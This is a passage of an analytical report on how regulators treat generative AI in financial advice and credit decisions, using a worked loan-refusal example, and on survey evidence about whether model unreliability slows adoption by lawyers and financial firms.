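FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, confirms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Firms must have a supervisory system that suits their business. Without creating new rules, FINRA also suggests that firms test models for accuracy, have people review outputs, and consider logging prompts, answers and the model version. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025) dates the report to 9 December 2025 and interprets it as a sign that FINRA expects firms to adopt the technology.

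Under separate, binding record-keeping rules, brokers must generally keep communications about their business for at least three years, and advisers must keep most required records for five. An assistant's message to a client can count as such a communication. To audit the advice, the firm also needs the facts given to the model, any documents the model retrieved and any changes an employee made before sending the answer, because rerunning the prompt may produce different advice.

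Agents complicate these records. In its next report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA warns that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little human checking. By then, a quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA suggests safeguards that include keeping detailed activity logs and denying agents access to systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts.

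The SEC has no special rule for advice from language models and relies on existing duties and examinations. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, such as software that steers customers towards products that earn the firm more, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In fiscal 2026 its examiners planned to check whether firms described their AI accurately and supervised its use adequately, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Releases Its 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025). In fiscal 2027 they will examine whether the risks, costs and time horizon of recommended products fit the client, according to Almazora's *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026).

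The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also relies on general rules. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and personal recommendations must be suitable. Under a separate regime, named senior managers are accountable for their areas of the business. The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when AI causes harm.

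### A chatbot outside the regulated firms

A general chatbot can give a saver much the same guidance as a regulated firm, without such a firm taking responsibility for it. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers those in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It excludes genuine publications with a general and regular circulation, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters that gave no personal advice.

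A chatbot that recommends particular funds to one saver looks less like a newsletter, but a subscription to a general-purpose chatbot isn't obviously payment for investment advice. How the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. Advice about how quickly to spend savings may fall outside the Act if it doesn't discuss securities.

In the UK, a business generally needs authorisation to advise on the merits of buying a particular investment, but not to explain how pensions work. A chatbot can do both in a single conversation. A user who loses money by following an unauthorised chatbot's advice usually cannot take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service or claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme.

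Ordinary consumer law still applies to what the chatbot's supplier promises. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. That case concerned claims about the product and didn't give users a general right to compensation when a chatbot is wrong. A supplier that warns users not to rely on its product for financial advice is also harder to accuse of deception.

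### One refused loan

The law is stricter about reasons when a lender refuses credit. A lender might, for example, score applicants on four factors and require a total of 120 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Applicant's points | Average among those who just pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 45% | 20 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | 10 | 20 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None | 40 | 37 |
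| Length of credit history | 9 years | 25 | 20 |
| Total | | 95 | 122 |

In the United States, Regulation B gives the applicant a right to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, and saying that they missed the required score is not enough. The official commentary says that one way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant with those who just passed. Here the applicant scored 25 points lower than those applicants on debt repayments and 10 lower on time in the job, so the notice would give those two reasons. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

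In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

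The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, if repayments of 35% of income would earn 45 points, the applicant would reach 120 and get the loan. If time in a job can earn at most 30 points, a longer job history alone would raise the total only to 115. Such an explanation shows the applicant what to change, which the US notice doesn't have to do.

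The GDPR right is clearest for decisions made solely by automated means, and a lender might argue that an employee made this one. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to a clear explanation when a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing.

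The EU AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders will also have duties, including assessing the effects on fundamental rights. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

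The Act also entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and of the main elements of that decision. This right covers high-risk systems and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it probably adds little for this applicant before the postponed date.

Now suppose a language model reads the application, refuses it and gives high debt and a short time in the job as its reasons.

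| Law | What the applicant should learn | Could the model's own account supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal factors that the lender actually considered | It could draft the notice, but the lender needs separate evidence that the factors are accurate |
| GDPR | How the lender used the applicant's data to reach the result | It could suggest that repayments of 35% would have been enough, but the lender must test this |
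| EU AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | It could describe the elements, but only the lender can establish how staff used the output |

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer, so the lender could test them by rerunning the application with one fact changed at a time. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 19 of 20 runs, but only 3 of 20 when repayments are changed to 35%, and 18 of 20 when time in the job is changed to three years. This is good evidence that debt mattered, but it leaves the role of time in the job uncertain, because that may have counted without being decisive, as it did on the scorecard.

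The lender should also vary facts that the model did not mention, such as the applicant's name or address, since these may reveal ethnicity. Testing every application this way would be slow. It would be simpler to let the scorecard decide and use the language model only to put the reasons into plain words. An employee or ordinary software can then check the wording against the scorecard's points.

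### Why few errors in finance become public

Public enforcement actions over language model errors in financial advice or audit are very rare, and there are few documented losses. The best-known AI cases concern other problems. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges of making false claims about their use of AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts about its lending practices, including its use of an automated underwriting model.

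In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used a language model to prepare the report, which contained invented references and a false quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed the errors because the government had published the report. Deloitte is one of the world's largest audit firms, but this report was consulting work, not an audit.

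An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes in a court filing, and a judge may then describe them in a public opinion. Most financial work has no such outside reader. A financial plan goes to a client who may be unable to check it, and an auditor's working papers normally stay private. US bank examiners do look for problems, but their reports are confidential. A firm that finds an error can correct it and compensate the client without announcing what caused it.

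Losses may also appear too late to trace. A saver whose plan ignored tax may not discover the shortfall for many years, and by then investment returns and changes in spending will have obscured its cause. Even when a company publicly corrects its accounts, it may not disclose whether a person or a model made the mistake.

There could also be fewer harmful errors to find. FINRA reports that its members use generative AI mainly to summarise documents and extract information, so employees may correct many mistakes before they reach a client. Accountants also reconcile figures against bank statements and other records, which can expose errors whatever their source. But in June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality.

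The small number of public cases is weak evidence that language models are reliable in finance. Where firms keep prompts, source documents and final advice, a regulator could have experts check a random sample of these records and publish the error rate without identifying clients. The check would also reveal mistakes that have not yet caused a loss.

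## Whether unreliability has slowed adoption

Akyürek and colleagues claimed that errors and opaque reasoning slow professional adoption, but they offered no adoption data. Surveys have since shown rapid growth. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that 94% of UK lawyers surveyed in mid-2026 used AI for legal work, up from 61% a year earlier and 11% in 2023. The claim could still be true, because adoption might have grown even faster if the tools had made fewer mistakes. Whether it is true also depends on what "adoption" means.

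### Four levels of adoption

A survey that reports adoption may be measuring any of four things:

1. An individual has used a tool for work.
2. The firm has deployed it.
3. Client work relies on its output after somebody reviews it.
4. People delegate work to it without full review.

Survey estimates of adoption depend on the question asked. In a hypothetical firm of 100 lawyers, 80 have tried a chatbot at work, and the firm has bought a research tool for all of them. Thirty use the tool for client work and check everything it produces, and two others no longer check its summaries. A survey of these lawyers could correctly put adoption at 80%, 100%, 30% or 2%.

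Errors should matter least to a lawyer who tries a chatbot and can ignore the answer, and most when people delegate work without full review, because a mistake may then reach the client before anyone notices it.

Surveys also differ in whether they count people or firms. If one firm with 900 lawyers uses AI and nine firms with ten lawyers each do not, 91% of the lawyers work at a firm that uses AI, but only 10% of the firms use it.

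In a survey by the legal technology company 8am, individual use of generative AI was more common than adoption by firms. According to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), 69% of respondents used generative AI for work, but only 46% said their firm had implemented general-purpose tools, and 34% said it had implemented tools made for lawyers.

Part of that gap probably comes from the wording. Solo practitioners made up 45% of the sample, and their personal use should be almost the same as their firm's. But some may use ChatGPT every day without thinking of it as something their firm has "implemented".

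### Lawyers and law firms

The table compares the 8am results with three other surveys. The 94% figure comes from LexisNexis' *Scaling up*. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) covers several professions. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) summarises the Best Law Firms survey from Best Lawyers, which ranks US firms.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Latest | Year before |
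|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, mid-2026 | 543 UK legal professionals | They use AI for legal work | 94% | 61% |
| 8am, September–October 2025 | More than 1,300 legal professionals, mostly in very small US firms | They use generative AI for work | 69% | 31% |
| Thomson Reuters, October–November 2025 | 1,514 professionals in law, tax, risk and government | Their organisation uses generative AI | 40% | 22% |
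| Best Law Firms, published November 2026 | US firms with 20 or more lawyers | The firm has fully implemented generative AI across multiple practice areas | 28% | 11% |
| Best Law Firms, published November 2026 | US firms with 150 or more lawyers | As above | 56% | 23% |

Reported adoption is lower when the measure is regular or established use rather than any use. Even within the LexisNexis survey, 94% of respondents used AI but only 34% used it daily. Fewer than a third said AI was embedded in their organisation's strategy and operations, and 43% said their organisation was experimenting but making slow progress. The Best Law Firms question comes closest to measuring a firm's commitment, though each firm decides what "fully implemented" means. None of these figures shows how much client work depends on AI.

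Some of the growth may also come from changes in the survey questions. The earlier 8am figures covered general-purpose tools, while the 69% figure appears to include legal products too.

Most of these surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both sell AI research tools. Thomson Reuters also drew its sample from its own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, which probably raised its figures. Firms that take part in a ranking may want to look up to date. These biases affect the levels more than the trends if the methods stay the same from year to year.

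The American Bar Association has less reason to exaggerate. Its 2024 survey of 512 lawyers in private practice found that 30% used AI, according to 2Civility's *Future Law*. Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA's Second Report* (2025) reports that by late 2025 an ABA task force had concluded that most legal professionals used AI.

Spending data also point to growth. LawNext's *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026) reports that US law firms' technology spending rose 9.7% in 2025, probably the fastest increase in the industry's history. The underlying data come from Thomson Reuters' *2026 State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which uses results reported by 184 firms. The total includes technology other than AI, so it doesn't show how much firms spent on assistants.

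Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used AI tools made for lawyers. A smaller share of lawyers used these tools than used older software such as electronic billing. Because deployment is now so common among the largest firms, any remaining effect of unreliability there would have to appear in how many lawyers use the tools and what they use them for.

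### Banks, brokers and accountants

Official figures for finance vary even more, partly because "AI" includes statistical models that banks used long before chatbots. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) quotes two surveys. In one, from early 2025, 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, while in the other, by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the figure was 75%. The financial software company Finastra put adoption at 99% in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*.

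All three figures could be accurate for their own samples. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, and the first survey included estate businesses. The 75% is also weak evidence about assistants, because foundation models, the general-purpose kind that includes language models, made up only 17% of the uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two regulators ran the survey again in 2026 and accepted responses until 31 July (Whittaker, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). The new results should allow a direct comparison with 2024.

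More than 85% of large supervised banks in the euro area use AI of some kind, according to a European Central Bank supervisor's speech, as summarised in iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). The EBA (2025), the EU's banking regulator, found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose AI or agents in processes that affect consumers. The most common uses included detecting fraud, which is a different task from advising customers.

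The most detailed data come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 81% were adopting AI at some level, but only 40% had moved beyond exploration and pilots. AI was transforming their organisation, according to 14% of firms overall, 6% of traditional institutions and 19% of fintechs (newer, technology-based firms). Firms assessed themselves, and because participation was voluntary, the sample probably favours those most interested in AI.

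The range of uses for generative AI among US brokers has grown quickly. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA listed three uses in one annual report and added a dozen in the next. The longer list doesn't show how many firms have adopted each use.

The Thomson Reuters survey found that 34% of tax firms used generative AI, compared with 41% of law firms. A later Thomson Reuters survey of 1,816 professionals, including auditors and accountants, found that 74% used AI several times a week, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). That figure combines all the professions, so it doesn't show whether auditors are more cautious than lawyers.

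### Slow compared with what?

Professionals don't appear to be adopting AI more slowly than other workers. In the euro area, 26% of workers used AI in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to research by European Central Bank economists reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Among UK lawyers, the share rose from 41% to 61% to 94% over roughly the same period. The samples and questions differ, but the gap is so large that lawyers are unlikely to be far behind.

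Adoption has been slower than professionals predicted. In the 2025 Thomson Reuters survey, 29% of respondents expected generative AI to become central to their organisation's work within a year. A year later, the share who said it was central had risen by only three percentage points. Thomson Reuters thinks organisations are now planning more carefully, but the earlier respondents may have been too optimistic.

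Neither comparison tests Akyürek and colleagues' claim, which is about what would have happened with better tools. Suppose 28% of firms have fully implemented AI, up from 11%, but 40% would have done so if models made no errors. Then unreliability has kept 12% of firms from fully implementing AI, even though adoption has more than doubled. Nobody can observe the 40%, so the evidence has to come from the reasons people give and how they behave.

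### Evidence that errors hold professionals back

Many professionals say that errors discourage them from using AI. About one in six respondents to the Thomson Reuters survey thought generative AI should not be part of their work, most commonly because of concerns about its reliability and accuracy. In the 8am survey, 39% said a lack of trust in the results was a significant barrier to their firm adopting it.

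ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* attributes slow growth in AI use partly to law firms restricting it over concerns about accuracy and ethics. It found that personal use rose from 27% to 31% between 2023 and 2024, while use by firms fell from 24% to 21%. The fall is weak evidence that firms cut back, because the share of respondents who were unsure whether their firm used AI rose from 10% to 15%, which could account for all of it.

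Yu and Talwalkar (*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, 2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or had studied people who did. Many worried about hallucinations and systems that could not explain their output. One participant from the legal field said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. The participant also pointed out that a lawyer remains responsible to the client even if a supplier promises to compensate the firm for a chatbot's errors.

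These interviews show that professionals consider reliability when deciding whether to use the tools, but can't show how often it is the deciding factor. Only two of the 16 participants came from law, and none from finance. Participants in all four fields also said attitudes were becoming more positive as people gained experience with the tools.

Errors can also delay adoption indirectly. The chief information officer of the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner told Bloomberg Law that its lawyers were eager to use AI. The delay came from the firm's limited capacity to vet tools, train staff and set up governance. Any new software requires some of this work, but software that can invent court cases requires more. A survey that recorded the firm's obstacle as "governance" would not show that unreliability contributed to the delay.

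### Growing use and growing concern

The share of UK legal professionals worried about inaccurate or fabricated output rose from 57% at the beginning of 2024 to 83% in mid-2026, according to LexisNexis. If 94% use AI and 83% are worried, at least 77% must be using it despite being worried. SurePoint's *2025 State of the Legal Industry Report* (2026) also found that 63% of mid-sized US firms had formally adopted generative AI, while 81% of firm leaders reported internal concern about its reliability and risks.

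Just over half of barristers use AI weekly, compared with three quarters of the whole sample of legal professionals. Barristers are only slightly more likely to worry about hallucinations (87% compared with 83%). That small difference is unlikely to explain the large difference in use, unless barristers worry much more intensely. They might, since they present their work directly to judges, who can sanction them for false citations.

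However, use would also have risen if unreliability had been slowing adoption and the tools then improved. Models scored much higher on professional benchmarks in 2026 than in 2025. Lawyers may have started using AI because it made fewer mistakes, even as news of court sanctions and their own experience made them more aware of the mistakes that remained. The trends alone don't show whether this happened or whether reliability never mattered much.

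### Other reasons for holding back

Confidentiality is the strongest alternative explanation for slow adoption in the legal surveys. In the 8am survey, 46% of respondents called data security a significant barrier and 42% named ethical concerns. Another concern was legal privilege, the rule that protects communications between lawyers and clients, which 39% named. The same share named lack of trust in the results.

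The LexisNexis survey gives a different order, with 83% worried about errors and 53% about leaks of confidential data. But when asked what they look for in a new technology supplier, lawyers most often cited strong privacy and security, at 59%. Lawyers may worry most about errors while confidentiality has more influence on what their firms buy.

Cost seems less important. Most of 8am's respondents worked alone or in firms with no more than five lawyers, where a subscription takes a larger share of the budget, but only 24% called cost a significant barrier. Another 40% called it a moderate one.

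Financial firms cite staffing and data problems more often than unreliable output as obstacles to adopting AI. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of firms considered hallucinations and unreliable output a top risk. But the difficulties they named most often in adopting AI were finding skilled staff (41%), the availability and quality of data (40%), financial resources (29%) and technology (28%). Unreliable output was not among the top six. These categories overlap, though, because poor data can make a model's answers unreliable. Regulators were more likely than firms to name opaque models as a top risk (56% compared with 37%).

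Billing by the hour could also discourage lawyers from saving time. In the earlier example of a four-hour memo, the assistant saved 50 minutes after the lawyer had checked every authority. At $300 an hour, the firm would bill $250 less. If the assistant were reliable enough for the lawyer to skip the checks, it would save three and a half hours, and the firm would bill $1,050 less. A firm with no other work to fill the time would therefore lose more income with a more reliable assistant.

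A busy firm can bill the time it saves with AI to another client, and many firms are busy. Billable hours at the US firms in the Thomson Reuters data rose by 2.5% in 2025. In the survey reported in ABA Journal's *Practice Technology*, 67% of firms still used hourly billing, but this hasn't prevented rapid growth in AI use.

Clients differ on whether they want their outside firms to use AI. Thomson Reuters found that 41% of law firms and 37% of tax firms had been told by some clients to use AI and by others not to. Fewer than 20% of corporate respondents required their outside firms to use it. In 8am's survey, only 6% of respondents said clients were requesting lower prices because of AI. Large firms may face more pressure to use AI. The managing partner of Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Law that most of its clients expect lawyers to use it.

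Firms may also cite reliability to hide commercial reasons for not adopting AI. One US chief legal officer told Thomson Reuters that outside firms claim AI would compromise quality, and added, "I think they are threatened by it." This is one client's suspicion, but surveys of stated concerns could overstate the role of reliability, because a firm can more easily tell a client that it is worried about accuracy than about its fees.

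### Changing how professionals use AI

Unreliability may affect how professionals use AI more than whether they use it. A lawyer who distrusts a chatbot can still ask it to shorten an email. The ABA task force found that legal professionals mostly used AI for fairly simple work, such as summaries, document review and client alerts. In finance, four of the five most common uses in the Cambridge survey were internal, such as automating processes and writing software. FINRA likewise reports that brokerage firms have started by using AI to improve internal efficiency.

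Professionals also use AI for tasks where errors can do harm. Legal research was the most common use both in the LexisNexis survey (69%) and among the legal professionals who used generative AI in the Thomson Reuters survey (80%). Invented and misused authorities do the most damage in research. Lawyers may accept the risk because they can read each source before relying on it.

How easily a user can spot a mistake may therefore matter as much as the stakes. One of Yu and Talwalkar's participants was comfortable asking AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong one would visibly fail. A formula can work and still refer to the wrong figure, but the participant's reasoning helps to explain the choice of task.

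Lawyers also say they prefer tools that show sources. In the LexisNexis survey, 81% felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, up from 65% at the start of 2024. LexisNexis sells such tools, so it benefits from this finding. The 8am survey suggests convenience matters at least as much. Among respondents whose firms had adopted legal products, 43% said they trusted the output more than that of general tools, but 52% cited the availability of AI in software they already used.

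Law firms have added safeguards as they adopted AI. According to Blake, the share of firms in the Best Law Firms survey that train staff on the risks of generative AI rose from 22% to 63% in a year, and the share with clear policies on its use in client matters rose from 14% to 47%. This suggests that firms may be responding to unreliability by controlling AI use instead of forbidding it, although the figures don't show whether anyone follows the policies.

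The surveys contain very little information about the review itself. Only 9% of LexisNexis's respondents worried that AI would increase the amount of work they have to review. This may be because checking takes less time than critics of legal AI assume, or because many lawyers don't check thoroughly. The survey data don't show which explanation is right.

Reliability probably matters most when people delegate work without fully reviewing it, but few surveys measure this kind of delegation. In a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey, fewer than 10% of professionals were ethically comfortable with AI representing clients in court or making final decisions on complex matters. Only 17% of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice, while 65% of tax and accounting professionals were comfortable with it recommending tax strategies. These answers concern ethics as well as accuracy, and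 they predate today's agents.

More recent figures show that organisations are starting to use agents, but not how closely people supervise them. In the Thomson Reuters survey from late 2025, 15% of professionals said their organisation used agents. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of financial firms were at least piloting them, including 23% that had moved beyond pilots. These figures do not distinguish an agent that drafts a report for an analyst to check from one that sends the report straight to a client.

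This evidence suggests that unreliability now does little to stop professionals from trying AI or firms from buying it. Unreliability probably still limits how much work they delegate to AI and how quickly they start using it for difficult client work. The first conclusion is much better supported than the second, which relies mainly on stated attitudes and on which tasks people use AI for.

### Data that would separate the explanations

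An experiment could change one obstacle at a time. For example, a supplier could give a more accurate version of its tool to a random half of its customers, at the same price and with the same data protection. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Change | If errors limit use | If confidentiality limits use | If hourly billing limits use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tool more accurate | Use rises | Little change | Little change, or a fall |
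| Run the same tool on the firm's own servers | Little change | Use rises | Little change |
| Charge clients a fixed fee | Little change | Little change | Use rises |

If unreliability mainly affects how lawyers use AI, making a tool more accurate would barely change how many of them use it. Lawyers would instead check its work less and give it harder tasks. To detect this, researchers would need to record task types, review time and corrections as well as logins. Lawyers would also have to know that the tool had improved, because people respond to the reliability they perceive.

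Such an experiment would need nearly 1,500 lawyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in use from 60% to 65%, and more if it assigned whole firms instead of individuals. It might need fewer to detect a change in how long lawyers spend checking, depending on how much that time varies.

Better surveys would also help. A bar association or regulator could ask the same people the same questions each year and cover all four levels of adoption. It could also ask firms that recently rejected a tool, or limited its use, for the assessments they wrote at the time. Those would be better evidence than a list of concerns ticked months later.

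Suppliers already hold logs of which tasks customers attempt and whether they open the cited sources. Researchers could learn a great deal from these logs about how customers review the assistants' work, without relying on customers' memories, although customers who open a source may not check it. Suppliers have a commercial reason to publish only favourable results, so independent researchers would need access to the data and the freedom to publish what they find.
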